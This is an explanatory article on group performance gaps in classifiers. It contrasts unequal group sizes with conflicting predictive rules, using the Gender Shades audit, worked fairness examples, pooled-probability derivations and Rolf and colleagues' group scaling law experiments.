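# Why classifiers work worse for some groups: unequal group sizes and conflicting predictive rules

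## Group gaps in classifiers and the two explanations for them

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into categories, such as loan applicants who will repay and those who will default. It learns from examples whose categories have already been recorded. When the cases are people, a classifier that does well on average often makes more errors for one sex, age group or language group than for another. This difference is called a group gap, and researchers have two main explanations for it. One is that the training data contain too few examples from the group with more errors. The other is that the same features predict different outcomes in different groups, so no single rule works well for every group, however many examples there are.

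### The Gender Shades audit

The best-known group gap is no longer current, but people still cite it as the standard case of missing data. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) audited three commercial services that guess a person's gender from a photograph, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. The test pictures were official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, with roughly even numbers of men and women and of darker and lighter skin. Microsoft's service misclassified 20.8% of darker-skinned women, Face++'s 34.5% and IBM's 34.7%. None of the services misclassified more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

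Buolamwini and Gebru suspected the training data. They had examined two public collections of faces that researchers use for testing, and lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one and 86.2% of the other. The vendors' own collections may have been similar, but none of the vendors disclosed what it had trained on. The two researchers also addressed a rival explanation, poor photographs. The African portraits were generally lower in quality than the European ones, so they looked separately at the South African portraits, which matched the European ones in resolution and whose subjects varied most in skin type. All of Microsoft's errors in that group were on darker-skinned women.

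Microsoft accepted the diagnosis when it announced an updated service in June 2018, writing that AI technologies are "only as good as the data used to train them". That August, auditors ran the same portraits through all three vendors' updated services. The difference in error rate between the best-served and worst-served groups had shrunk from 20.8 percentage points to 1.5 at Microsoft, from about 34 to about 4 at Face++, and from about 34 to about 17 at IBM.

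The result of Microsoft's update supports the missing-data explanation less strongly than it appears to, because the company made several changes at once. It expanded and revised its training data, started new data collections focused on skin tone, gender and age, and reworked the classifier. The result doesn't show how much each change contributed. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) still attributes the original failure to imbalanced training data and to how vendors evaluated their products.

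In their audit, Buolamwini and Gebru remark that darker skin may go together with facial geometries, or ways of displaying gender, that were rarer in the training data. They meant this as a point about missing examples, but differences in how groups display gender could cause errors even with plenty of examples. Suppose that short hair strongly suggests a man in one group but barely does in another. A classifier that relies on hair length will then do badly on the second group, and more photographs of that group will help only if the rest of the picture reveals which group a face belongs to.

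Tests since 2017 have continued to find group gaps in face software. The National Physical Laboratory (2025) tested the software British police use to search a database of faces. According to Quinn, in *ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Police Facial Recognition Bias*, the software's false positive identification rate, the share of searches for people not in the database that still return a match, was 0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. The Home Office has since bought a replacement and says police can run it at settings with no significant variation between groups. Singal (2026), in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*, reports that gaps persist in the US government's latest tests of face matching. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) tested gender classifiers on computer-generated faces and found that one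 of them, InsightFace, classified only 12.3% of "unhappy" women correctly in the worst case, while its accuracy on men never fell below 72.5%.

### Average error and group share

Some notation makes the two explanations precise. Write X for the features that a classifier receives, Y for the true outcome (1 or 0, "positive" or "negative", with no judgement about which is better), and A for the person's group. Developers usually train one model on everybody's examples together and apply it to everybody. This is a pooled classifier. Training searches a model class, the set of rules that the learning method can choose from, for the rule with the lowest average error, or in practice the lowest value of some smoother stand-in for error. With two groups, the average error of a rule h is

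error(h) = w₁ · e₁(h) + w₂ · e₂(h)

where e₁ and e₂ are the error rates within each group and w₁ and w₂ are the groups' fractions of the data. In the training data, such a fraction is the group share.

The Gender Shades figures show how the mix of groups in a test set affects the overall error rate. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the portraits in the audit, and Microsoft's 20.8% error rate on them contributes 4.4 percentage points to its overall rate of 6.3%. Darker-skinned men contribute 1.5 points, lighter-skinned women 0.4 and lighter-skinned men none. In IJB-A, one of the two older collections, darker-skinned women are 4.4% of the people and lighter-skinned men are 59.4%. With that mix, the same four error rates would average 2.2%, about a third of the rate in the audit.

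Training minimizes the same kind of average. Cutting the error of a group with a 5% share by ten points lowers the average by half a point, while cutting the error of the other 95% by one point lowers it by nearly a full point. A learning method that can make only one of these improvements will therefore favor the second. Than (2026) notes in *No-Free-Fairness* that, because smaller groups contribute less to the average, poor performance on them can look minor in aggregate evaluation figures.

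### Measures of a gap

Whether there is a gap between groups can depend on the measure. *A Review of Fairness and A Practical Guide* (2024) relays an example about predicting which thieves will reoffend. Professionals reoffend with a probability of 90% and amateurs with 10%, whichever group they belong to. Group 1 has 100 professionals and 10 amateurs, and group 2 has 10 professionals and 100 amateurs. A classifier predicts that every professional will reoffend and that no amateur will.

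| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffends, predicted to reoffend (true positive) | 90 | 9 |
| Reoffends, not predicted to (false negative) | 1 | 10 |
| Does not reoffend, predicted to (false positive) | 10 | 1 |
| Does not reoffend, not predicted to (true negative) | 9 | 90 |
| Base rate: fraction who reoffend | 83% | 17% |
| Accuracy: fraction predicted correctly | 90% | 90% |
| True positive rate: of those who reoffend, fraction predicted to | 99% | 47% |
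| False positive rate: of those who do not, fraction predicted to | 53% | 1% |
| Selection rate: fraction predicted to reoffend | 91% | 9% |

The accuracy gap is zero, the equal opportunity gap (the difference in true positive rates) is about 52 points, and the selection rate gap is 82 points. Papers on fairness report all of these, and some add measures that combine gaps. For example, *The Disparate Benefits of Deep Ensembles* (Schweighofer, Arnaiz-Rodriguez et al., 2025) uses the differences in selection rate and in true positive rate, plus the average of the gaps in true and false positive rates.

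The classifier in the table is also Bayes-optimal, meaning that no other rule using this one feature has a lower error on these people, overall or within either group. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) restates a known bound: if a classifier selects both groups at the same rate, the two groups' error rates must add up to at least the difference between their base rates. Here that difference is 65 points, so equalizing the selection rates would raise the sum of the error rates from 20 points to at least 65.

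Differences and ratios can also give different impressions of the same gap. The British police figures for white and Black people differ by less than six percentage points, but one is nearly 140 times the other. Than prefers ratios because a small absolute difference can hide a large relative harm when errors are rare. However, some papers use "disparate impact" for the ratio of two groups' selection rates, and others use it for the ratio of their accuracies. In the table, the selection-rate ratio is 0.10 and the accuracy ratio is 1, so the two ratios need separate names.

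### Four ways in which groups can differ

Groups can differ in size. Shahbazi, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Bias in Data*, give the example of a medical data set on adults in which pregnant people make up 5%. Even a perfectly random sample will contain few of them, and careless sampling makes this worse. A model will tend to be less reliable for pregnant people because it has fewer cases to learn from.

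They can differ in the distribution of their features, as the two groups of thieves do. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (Jones and Glocker, 2025) gives a medical example in which clinics in different places refer patients for ultrasound at different stages of a disease, so the scans differ from place to place.

The base rate, P(Y=1 | A=a), can also differ between groups. Incomes vary with age and sex, and many diseases are more common in some populations than in others.

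Finally, groups can differ in their predictive rule, P(Y=1 | X=x, A=a), which is the probability of the outcome for a person of group a with features x. This rule is also called the mechanism or the labelling function. Two groups' rules conflict when the same features call for different predictions. Rules can also differ without conflicting. For example, if people with the same features have a 60% probability of the outcome in one group and 90% in the other, the best prediction is "yes" for both.

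These differences are related. A group's base rate is its predictive rule averaged over its features, so the thieves' base rates differ only because the mix of professionals and amateurs differs. Being small puts a group at a disadvantage only if its features or predictive rule also differ from the large group's. If both were the same, the classifier could learn everything it needed from the large group's examples.

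The missing-data explanation attributes gaps to group size, and the conflict explanation attributes them to differences in the predictive rule. Some gaps have neither cause. In the thieves example, the groups are equal in size and follow the same rule, but the equal opportunity gap is still 52 points. Noise can also produce a gap. If the features determine the outcome less well in one group, that group will have more errors even under its own best rule. Than proves separate limits for irreducible noise, finite data and model classes that cannot express what a subgroup needs, so a gap in a real system may well have several causes.

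Wrong labels in the training data can also make a classifier less accurate for one group, and they can be mistaken for conflicting predictive rules. In one of Jones and Glocker's examples, a language model extracts diagnoses from radiology reports less reliably in some languages than in others, so the disease appears to look different in different groups when it does not. Jones and Glocker tested the effect of such errors on eleven pairings of a medical image collection with a patient attribute such as sex or age. They relabelled a random 25% of the diseased patients in one group as healthy, then compared the resulting models with models trained on the correct labels. Where a patient's group was hard to tell from the images, accuracy did not fall significantly, because the classifier applied what it had learned from the correctly labelled group. The easier the group was to tell from the images,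 the more accuracy fell for the mislabelled group. *Quantifying and mitigating the impact of label errors on model disparity metrics* (2023) points out a separate problem, which is that errors in the test labels make the audit itself unreliable.

### Two kinds of balanced data

Balancing the data is the obvious way to test whether too few examples cause the gap, but "balanced" has two meanings. Size-balanced data contain equal numbers from each group. Cell-balanced data contain equal numbers in every combination of group and outcome, so two groups with two possible outcomes give four equal cells. *Synthetic Data Augmentation for Fairness under Data Imbalance* (Ma, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) analyses both. Balancing by size changes the group shares but leaves the distribution within each group unchanged. Balancing the cells also sets every group's base rate to one half, which changes the predictive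 rules in the training data.

Cell-balancing can create a difference between rules where there was none, as the thieves show. Their two groups are already equal in size, and professionals in both reoffend with a probability of 90%. If the data are reweighted so that all four cells count equally, that probability becomes 65% in group 1 and 98% in group 2. The reweighting also fails to close the gap, because the best single rule still picks out the professionals and nobody else. An experiment on cell-balanced data therefore changes more than representation, and its result is weaker evidence about group size than one might think.

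Ma and colleagues also give a way to measure how much of a gap balancing the groups would remove. The amount is the equal opportunity gap of the best classifier for the data as they are, minus the gap of the best classifier for balanced data, with both measured on the real population. The second gap is the part that would remain if every group were equally represented. The same calculation works with any other measure of the gap.

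Equal representation involves both a group's share of the data and its number of examples. A group that supplies 5% of ten million examples has plenty of data, with half a million examples, but only 5% of the weight in the average loss that training minimises. When groups' predictive rules conflict, that weight helps determine which group's rule the pooled classifier follows.

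## What group shares do when data are unlimited

Suppose a training set is so large that every combination of features and outcome appears in the same proportion as in the population. Scarce examples then cannot explain any gap in accuracy between groups. A small group is at a disadvantage only because it has less weight in the average error.

*The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (2018) gives an example of how this weight can matter. Most applicants to a college come from a population that hires tutors for the SAT (an American admissions test), takes it several times and reports only the best score. Applicants from a smaller population do none of this. The majority therefore has higher scores, and the same score corresponds to different college results in the two populations. A classifier that ignores group must treat a given score the same way for everyone. The paper argues that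 if it cannot fit both populations, it will fit the majority. This is roughly right, but group sizes only partly determine the prediction.

### The pooled probability

With unlimited data and a model class that contains every possible rule, training a pooled classifier finds the Bayes-optimal rule for the pooled data. For each combination of features x, this rule predicts "positive" if at least half of all the people with those features are positive.

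Call the two groups A and B, and let w be B's share of the data, so that A's share is 1 − w. Write f_A(x) for how common the features x are within group A (a probability, or a density if the features vary continuously). Write r_A(x) for group A's predictive rule, the probability that a member of A with features x is positive. Define f_B(x) and r_B(x) in the same way for B. People from A with features x make up (1 − w) · f_A(x) of the data, and a fraction r_A(x) of them are positive. Adding the corresponding amounts for B, and dividing the positives at x by everyone at x, gives

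P(Y=1 | X=x) = [(1 − w) · f_A(x) · r_A(x) + w · f_B(x) · r_B(x)] / [(1 − w) · f_A(x) + w · f_B(x)]

The pooled probability is thus an average of the two groups' own probabilities, each weighted by the group's share multiplied by how common x is among its members.

Suppose that B supplies 10% of the data and that, among people with features x, 20% of A and 90% of B are positive. If x is equally common in both groups, the pooled probability is 27%, so the classifier predicts "negative", which is wrong for 90% of the members of B with x. If x is instead twenty times as common in B as in A, the weights are 0.9 for A and 2 for B, and the pooled probability is 68%. The classifier then predicts "positive", which is right for 90% of them. A small group can therefore determine the predictions for features that few people outside it have.

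Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro (2020), in *Minimax Pareto Fairness*, prove that this average is also the best prediction under squared error and cross-entropy, two common training losses. Their result holds for any positive group weights, so it still applies when developers reweight the groups. They also split each group's loss into two parts. The first is the loss the group would have under its own predictive rule, which no choice of weights can change. The second measures how far the pooled probability lies from that rule, averaged over the group's members.

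The second part is zero for both groups, whatever the weights, if they share a predictive rule. It also shrinks to zero as group membership becomes easier to predict from the features, since almost everybody with a given x then comes from the same group. *To Split or Not to Split* (2020) reaches a similar conclusion about how much separate classifiers improve on the best pooled one. The improvement depends on how much the groups' predictive rules differ if their features have the same distribution, and it is zero if the groups have no feature values in common. Conflicting rules therefore do the most harm when the groups have similar features.

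### How a change in group share moves predictions

Ma and colleagues work out how the pooled probability changes when a group's share changes but everything within the groups stays the same. They use log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of a positive outcome to the probability of a negative one. Log-odds are zero when the probability is one half, so the classifier predicts "positive" wherever they are zero or more.

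Let q₁(x) be the density of positive people with features x in the pooled data, and q₀(x) the density of negative ones:

q₁(x) = (1 − w) · f_A(x) · r_A(x) + w · f_B(x) · r_B(x)

q₀(x) = (1 − w) · f_A(x) · (1 − r_A(x)) + w · f_B(x) · (1 − r_B(x))

The pooled log-odds are log q₁(x) − log q₀(x). Differentiating with respect to w and putting the two terms over a common denominator cancels most of the numerator and leaves

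d(log-odds at x) / dw = f_A(x) · f_B(x) · (r_B(x) − r_A(x)) / (q₁(x) · q₀(x))

The densities in this formula are never negative, so the sign depends on r_B(x) − r_A(x). Raising B's share raises the log-odds where B's members are more likely to be positive than A's members with the same features, and lowers them where B's members are less likely to be positive. The share has no effect if the two rules agree at x or if only one group has members there. In the example with x equally common in both groups, raising B's share from 10% to 50% raises the pooled probability from 27% to 55%, which changes the prediction.

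Size-balancing can also change a prediction only by a limited amount. Balancing a data set with 90% from A and 10% from B multiplies the weight of each member of B by 5 and the weight of each member of A by 5/9. The odds of a positive at x rise most, ninefold, when all the positives at x come from B and all the negatives from A. A prediction can therefore switch from negative to positive only where the pooled probability of a positive was at least 10%. If the larger group supplies a fraction α of the data, balancing can change the odds by a factor of at most α/(1 − α).

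### A lower bound on the gap

Ma and colleagues use this formula to prove a theorem about the equal opportunity gap. Group A supplies a fraction α of the data, with α above one half. The theorem compares the best pooled classifier for these data with the best pooled classifier for size-balanced data. Its conditions concern the features just below the cut-off, meaning those that the first classifier marks as negative but that balancing might be able to switch. If α is 90%, these are the features with a pooled probability between 10% and 50%. There are four main conditions:

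- Just below the cut-off, raising B's share increases the log-odds at a rate of at least s, where s is greater than zero. Just above the cut-off, raising B's share does not lower them.
- Among the positive people just below the cut-off, the fraction who belong to B exceeds B's fraction of all positives by at least k, which is also greater than zero.
- Enough positive people have log-odds close to the cut-off. Their density along the log-odds scale is at least d there.
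- After balancing, A's true positive rate is still at least as high as B's.

The proof first shows that balancing switches some predictions from negative to positive and none the other way. By the second condition, these switches benefit positive members of B at a higher rate than positive members of A, so B's true positive rate rises by more. By the third, the switches affect a substantial number of people. Write b_A and b_B for the groups' fractions of all positives. Then

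equal opportunity gap ≥ k · d · s · (α − ½) / (b_A · b_B)

and balancing reduces the gap by at least this amount. For example, suppose that A supplies 90% of the data and 90% of the positives, and that k is 0.2, d is 0.1 and s is 1. The bound is then about nine percentage points. It grows in proportion to A's excess over one half as long as the other quantities stay fixed. They need not, because k and d also depend on the mix of groups in the data.

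Ma and colleagues' theorem describes a joint effect, in which unequal group sizes determine how much a difference between the groups' predictive rules harms the smaller group. Its first condition requires the rules to differ for almost all features near the cut-off. If the groups share a rule, the rate s is zero and the theorem gives no gap. Ma and colleagues write that "group-size imbalance alone creates a gap", which is correct in the sense they intend, that the gap grows even though nothing within either group has changed.

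The first condition also specifies the direction of the difference. Suppose members of B are less likely to be positive than members of A with the same features, perhaps because the outcome is rarer in B. Giving B more weight then makes the classifier predict positive less often, which can lower B's true positive rate even as accuracy for B improves.

The theorem so far concerns the best possible classifiers, but Ma and colleagues prove the same bound, minus an error term, for a trained classifier. Part of this term shrinks as data accumulate, and the rest depends on how well the model class can match the pooled probabilities. They also ran a simulation with 15 features, whose distributions differed by group and outcome. The training set always had 6,000 examples and both base rates were one half, while the number of examples from B fell from 3,000 to 60. As B shrank, the equal opportunity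 gap of a logistic regression generally rose, while its overall accuracy stayed fairly stable. Sampling noise probably explains little of the increase, because a single small model learned from all 6,000 examples each time.

### Balanced groups with conflicting rules

A small example shows how large a gap can be when sizes, features and base rates are balanced. The only feature, X, is 1 for half of each group and 0 for the other half. In group A, the probability of a positive outcome is 0.9 at X=1 and 0.1 at X=0. In group B, it is 0.3 at X=1 and 0.7 at X=0. Both base rates are 50%, so if the groups are equal in size, the data are cell-balanced as well as size-balanced.

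The pooled probability is then 60% at X=1 and 40% at X=0, so the best pooled rule predicts "positive" at X=1 and "negative" at X=0. It is right for 90% of A and 30% of B, so a coin toss would be more accurate for B. The accuracy gap and the equal opportunity gap are both 60 points, although the classifier selects half of each group.

For any other share w of group B, the pooled probability is 0.9 − 0.6w at X=1 and 0.1 + 0.6w at X=0. Both equal one half when w is two thirds, so the best pooled rule stays the same below that share and both predictions flip above it.

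| B's share | Pooled probability at X=1 | Pooled probability at X=0 | Accuracy for A | Accuracy for B | Extra squared error for A | Extra squared error for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 84% | 16% | 90% | 30% | 0.004 | 0.292 |
| 50% | 60% | 40% | 90% | 30% | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| 60% | 54% | 46% | 90% | 30% | 0.130 | 0.058 |
| 75% | 45% | 55% | 10% | 70% | 0.203 | 0.023 |
| 90% | 36% | 64% | 10% | 70% | 0.292 | 0.004 |

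The classifier switches to B's rule only when B exceeds two thirds of the data, because the outcome is less predictable in B. A's probabilities are 0.4 away from one half and B's are only 0.2 away, so two members of B count as much as one member of A. When B supplies 60% of the data, it is the majority, but the classifier still follows A's rule. The claim in *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* that the majority wins therefore needs qualifying. At each x where the groups' rules conflict, the classifier follows the group with the larger product of its share of the data, how common x is in the group, and the distance of the group's probability from one half.

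Separate classifiers for A and B show how much of the 60-point accuracy gap is due to noise and how much to conflict. A's classifier is right 90% of the time, and B's, which predicts "positive" at X=0, is right 70% of the time. This 20-point difference is due to noise, since it remains when each group has its own best rule. The other 40 points are due to conflict, since B loses them by having to follow A's rule. *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (2018) proves that when noise differs between groups, no model can close the gap without more information or a departure from Bayes-optimal predictions. Here, closing the last 20 points would take a better feature for B or deliberately worse predictions for A.

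How much of a gap is due to conflict depends on the measure. The last two columns of the table come from applying the decomposition by Martinez and colleagues to predicted probabilities. They give the squared distance between the pooled probability and each group's own probability, which is the squared error that conflict adds for that group. It changes smoothly with the group share. At equal shares it is 0.09 for both groups, so conflict contributes nothing to the gap in squared error, which is due entirely to noise. The gap in accuracy is different because a yes-or-no prediction at each x can suit only one group.

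The theorem of Ma and colleagues does not apply to this example because it requires positive people at every level of log-odds just below the cut-off. A single binary feature produces only two levels, so the accuracies jump at two thirds and are otherwise constant.

The conflict disappears if the classifier also receives each person's group as a feature. A single model can then learn a different prediction for each combination of group and X, and it reaches 90% and 70%. Any other feature that reveals the group would have the same effect.

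### A shared rule that the model class cannot express

Group share can also matter when the groups follow the same predictive rule. Suppose a feature x takes the values 0, 1 and 2, and the outcome is positive when x is 1 and negative otherwise. Half of group A has x=0 and half has x=1. Half of group B has x=1 and half has x=2. There is no noise, because x completely determines the outcome. The groups' rules agree at x=1, the only value they share.

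The log-odds therefore do not depend on group share, and a classifier that can choose any rule makes no errors in either group. A classifier restricted to a single threshold must predict "positive" on one side of a cut-off and "negative" on the other. The rule "positive if x is at least 1" is right for all of A but wrong for the half of B with x=2. The rule "positive if x is at most 1" is right for all of B but wrong for the half of A with x=0. No other single-threshold rule is right for more than half of either group.

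The larger group now gets 100% accuracy and the smaller one 50%. If the groups are equal in size, the two rules tie, and choosing either one leaves a 50-point accuracy gap. The equal opportunity gap is zero under either rule, because both rules correctly mark everyone at x=1 as positive and all the errors are false positives.

Logistic regression behaves similarly, although it minimizes a smoother loss. If B supplies 40% of the data, the best fit gives probabilities of about 0.41 at x=0, 0.51 at x=1 and 0.61 at x=2. Applying a cut-off of one half to these probabilities gives the predictions that suit A.

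*Multi-group Learning for Hierarchical Groups* (2024) covers the general case, in which each group may have a different best rule within the model class and there may be no single rule in the class that does well for every group. Rothblum and Yona, who introduced this learning problem in 2021, assumed that the class contains a rule that is nearly optimal for all groups at once. The threshold example violates that assumption. The 2024 paper does not make it, and its goal is a single predictor that does nearly as well in each group as that group's own best rule. In the threshold example, "positive only at x=1" is such a predictor, but it is not a single-threshold rule.

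If the model class allows intermediate rules, group share can lead to a compromise between the groups. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025) studies linear models for two groups under squared error. Minimizing a weighted average of the groups' errors gives a model between the two groups' best models, and the weights determine where it lies. If the class has only a few thresholds and none in between, the chosen rule suits only one group.

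A rule with two thresholds removes the problem in this example, as adding group as a feature did in the previous one. Whether two groups need different rules therefore depends on the classifier's features and model class. A gap that seems to come from conflicting rules under a linear model may disappear under a more flexible model with the same data.

### Groups with identical distributions

If the two groups have the same joint distribution of features and outcomes, a pooled classifier that ignores group has the same expected error in both, because a rule's error within a group depends only on the rule and that distribution. This is true of every rule that training might produce, so it holds for any model class and any amount of training data, whether the smaller group supplies 40% of the data or 1%. A test on a small sample may still show a difference by chance.

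A shared predictive rule does not guarantee this. In the earlier example of the thieves, the best pooled classifier and its 52-point equal opportunity gap are the same at every group share.

When data are limited, training a separate classifier for each group can create a performance gap even between identical groups, because the smaller group's classifier has fewer examples to learn from.

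## How too few examples raise a group's error

A finite training set matches the population only roughly, so a trained model differs somewhat from the best rule in its model class. Statisticians call the resulting extra error "estimation error", and it shrinks as the training set grows. The size of this error for a small group depends on which parts of the model can be learned only from that group's examples.

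In linear regression, which predicts a number instead of a category, the effect of having too few examples can be calculated exactly. Suppose a training set has 950 members of group A and 50 of group B. The outcome is a weighted sum of 20 features plus random noise with variance v. Both groups have the same weights and the same feature distribution, which is normal with mean zero. Even a perfect model has an expected squared error of v. A model that learns the weights of d features from n examples has an expected squared error of v · (1 + d/(n − d − 1)).

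With a separate model for each group, the extra error is 20/929 of v (2.2%) for A and 20/29 of v (69%) for B. With a pooled model, it is 2.0% of v for both groups. The groups follow the same rule here, so the whole gap comes from training separately.

Now suppose that B's outcomes are higher than A's by a fixed amount among people with the same features. A pooled model can handle this if it receives each person's group and learns a separate intercept (a constant added to the prediction) for each. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, show that the expected squared error for group g is then about

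v · (1 + 1/n_g + d/n)

where n_g is the number of examples from the group and n is the total. Everybody's examples help to estimate the weights, but only the group's own members help to estimate its intercept. The intercept is essentially an average of n_g noisy values, and such an average has a variance of v/n_g.

| Model | Extra error for A (950 examples) | Extra error for B (50 examples) |
|---|---|---|
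| Separate model for each group | 2.2% | 69% |
| Pooled model, identical groups | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Pooled model with an intercept for each group | 2.1% | 4.0% |

In the model with two intercepts, adding 50 examples from B would cut B's extra error from 4.0% to 2.9%. Adding 1,000 examples from A would cut it only to 3.0%, and examples from A could never bring it below 2%, however many were added.

Without each person's group as an input, this model would have to use one intercept for everyone, and more data would not remove the resulting error. Adding group as a feature replaces that error with an estimation error, which is large when the group has few examples.

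### The group scaling law

Rolf and colleagues propose a general formula for how a group's error depends on the data:

error_g ≈ σ_g² · n_g^(−p) + τ_g² · n^(−q) + δ_g

It extends a law from *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* by adding the term with n, through which other groups' data can help.

The own-example term, σ_g² · n_g^(−p), is the error that only the group's own examples can reduce. The constant σ_g sets the term's size, and the exponent p sets how fast it shrinks as the group's examples increase. If p is 1, doubling the group's examples halves the term, but if p is one half, halving the term takes four times as many examples. The total-data term, τ_g² · n^(−q), is the error that examples from any group can reduce. The floor, δ_g, is the error that remains with unlimited data. It includes noise and any loss from a model class that cannot express the predictive rule the group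 needs.

The three models in the table correspond to three cases of the law. With separate classifiers, other groups' data have no effect, so τ_g is zero. If group membership is irrelevant to the prediction and the model class reflects this, σ_g is zero and only the total sample size matters. With shared weights and an intercept for each group, both terms are present, with p and q equal to 1, σ_g² and δ_g equal to v, and τ_g² about d times v.

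The law applies only above some minimum group size. A separate model's extra error is close to d/n_g when the number of examples in the group, n_g, is much larger than the number of features, d. With 20 features and 50 examples, that approximation gives 40%, but the correct value is 69%.

The law also assumes that the floor does not depend on group shares, which can fail when predictive rules conflict. In the earlier example, raising B's share from 50% to 75% cut its error from 70% to 30% even with unlimited data, where the law predicts the same error for both shares. Fitting the law to such data would attribute some of the effect of B's share to the own-example term. A large fitted σ_g therefore shows that a group's error falls as its examples increase, but not that estimation error is the reason.

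### The allocation that minimizes population error

Suppose a developer can afford n examples and wants the lowest error for the population as a whole. Let γ_g be group g's fraction of the population and w_g its share of the training data. The population error is the sum of γ_g · error_g over the groups. With n fixed, only the own-example terms depend on the shares, so the developer needs to minimize the sum of

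γ_g · σ_g² · w_g^(−p)

with shares that add up to 1. At the minimum, moving a few examples from one group to another makes no difference, so the benefit of a slightly larger share, p · γ_g · σ_g² · w_g^(−(p+1)), must be the same for every group. Solving for the shares gives

w_g = (γ_g · σ_g²)^(1/(p+1)) / [sum of (γ_h · σ_h²)^(1/(p+1)) over all groups h]

If a group makes up 10% of the population, p equals 1, and σ is the same for both groups, the groups' shares of the sample should be proportional to the square roots of 0.1 and 0.9. The second root is three times the first, so the small group should supply 25% of the sample. The next table gives the own-example terms for three allocations, in units of σ²/n.

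| Small group's share of the sample | Term for the small group | Term for the large group | Population average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| 25% | 4 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 50% | 2 | 2 | 2.0 |

Sampling groups in proportion to their size is no better for the population as a whole than sampling them equally, and it makes the small group's own-example term five times as large. Small groups gain the most from extra examples because this term falls steeply at first. Rolf and colleagues prove that, when σ is the same for all groups, any group whose share of the population is average or below should receive at least that share of the sample.

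The 25% figure depends on the constants. If p is one half, it falls to 19%. If instead the small group's σ² is a ninth of the large group's, it falls to 10%, the group's fraction of the population. The formula holds only if p is the same for every group.

*The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* analyses a different case, in which the features have different coefficients in each group but the groups must share one linear model. Each group's sampling error enters the shared model multiplied by the weight a planner gives to that group's error, so its contribution to the expected squared error is proportional to the weight squared divided by n_g. In the model of Rolf and colleagues, the contribution is proportional to γ_g divided by n_g^p, because a badly learned part harms only the group it belongs to. If noise and feature variability are equal across groups, the best sample sizes in the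 shared model are proportional to the weights, so a group with a weight of 10% should supply 10% of the sample.

That result assumes the planner already knows how the features vary within each group, as a lender might if it had application forms from everyone but repayment records for only a few borrowers. If the planner has to learn this variation from the same sample, and the groups' rules are very different, the best allocation moves towards equal numbers from each group.

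The same analysis shows that having few examples from a group does not necessarily harm that group more than others. Both groups receive the same imperfect model, so if the features vary in the same way in both groups and the planner knows how they vary, sampling error adds the same expected amount to each group's error, even if one group supplied far fewer examples. In any one sample, however, chance can move the model towards one group's rule and away from the other's, giving the first group a lower error than it would have under the ideal shared model.

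### Experiments on five data sets

Rolf and colleagues tested their law on data where they could choose the group shares:

- CIFAR-4 contains small photographs of birds, horses, cars and planes. The model predicts whether the subject moves by air or by land, and the groups are animals and vehicles.
- ISIC contains photographs of skin lesions, which the model classifies as benign or malignant. The groups are patients aged 55 or over and younger patients.
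- Goodreads contains book reviews, from which the model predicts the reviewer's rating. The groups are history and fantasy books.
- Mooc contains records of students on online courses, and the model predicts who earns a certificate. The groups are students with at most a secondary education and students with more.
- Adult contains US census records from 1994. The model predicts who earns more than $50,000, and the groups are women and men.

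For each data set they first held the total fixed, at between 3,897 and 50,000 examples, and varied one group's share from 0% to 100%. They then varied the total as well. This gave 124 combinations of group sizes, and they trained ten models on each. Finally they fitted the law separately for each group, with separate exponents. The error measure was the error rate for CIFAR-4 and Adult, the mean absolute error for Goodreads, and 1 minus the AUROC for ISIC and Mooc. (The AUROC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.)

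| Data set | Group | σ | p | τ | q | δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-4 | Animals | 1.9 | 0.47 | ≈0 | 2.0 | 0.001 |
| CIFAR-4 | Vehicles | 1.6 | 0.54 | ≈0 | 2.0 | 0.001 |
| ISIC | 55 or over | 0.61 | 0.20 | ≈0 | 1.9 | ≈0 |
| ISIC | Under 55 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.61 | 0.30 | ≈0 |
| Goodreads | History | 0.16 | 0.074 | 2.5 | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| Goodreads | Fantasy | 0.62 | 0.020 | 3.1 | 0.39 | ≈0 |
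| Mooc | At most secondary | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.73 | 0.63 | ≈0 |
| Mooc | More than secondary | 0.038 | 0.068 | 0.54 | 0.61 | ≈0 |
| Adult | Women | 0.078 | 0.018 | 0.43 | 0.59 | ≈0 |
| Adult | Men | 0.066 | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.16 |

In CIFAR-4, each group's error depended almost entirely on the number of examples from that group. Quadrupling the pictures of animals roughly halved the error on animals, while extra pictures of vehicles had almost no effect on it. Telling birds from horses probably has little in common with telling planes from cars. In ISIC, the error on younger patients fell as the total amount of data grew, while the error on older patients seemed to fall only with more examples of older patients.

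In the text and tabular data, the total number of examples mattered more than the number from the group itself. For women in the Adult dataset, ten times as many examples of women would shrink the own-example term by only 4%, while ten times as much data overall would shrink the total-data term by 74%. In data like these, a model can work fairly well for a group that makes up a small part of the training set, because it learns most of the relevant patterns from the whole set.

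The fits are less informative than they look in the table. An own-example term that shrinks by 4% when the data grow tenfold is nearly constant, so it is hard to distinguish from the floor. For women in Adult, the estimate of σ is 0.078 with a standard deviation of 0.051, and that of δ is close to zero with a standard deviation of 0.052. We therefore can't tell from these data whether the remaining error would fall slowly with more examples of women or not fall at all. Rolf and colleagues warn against taking the individual parameters literally, since a range of values fits about equally well. The fitted exponents also differ between groups, so the allocation formula does not strictly apply.

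The experiments support the allocation example's general pattern better than they support any particular parameter. Population error hardly changed over a wide middle range of group shares, although the groups' own errors could change considerably. In CIFAR-4, population error rose sharply only when animals made up less than 10% or more than 80% of the data.

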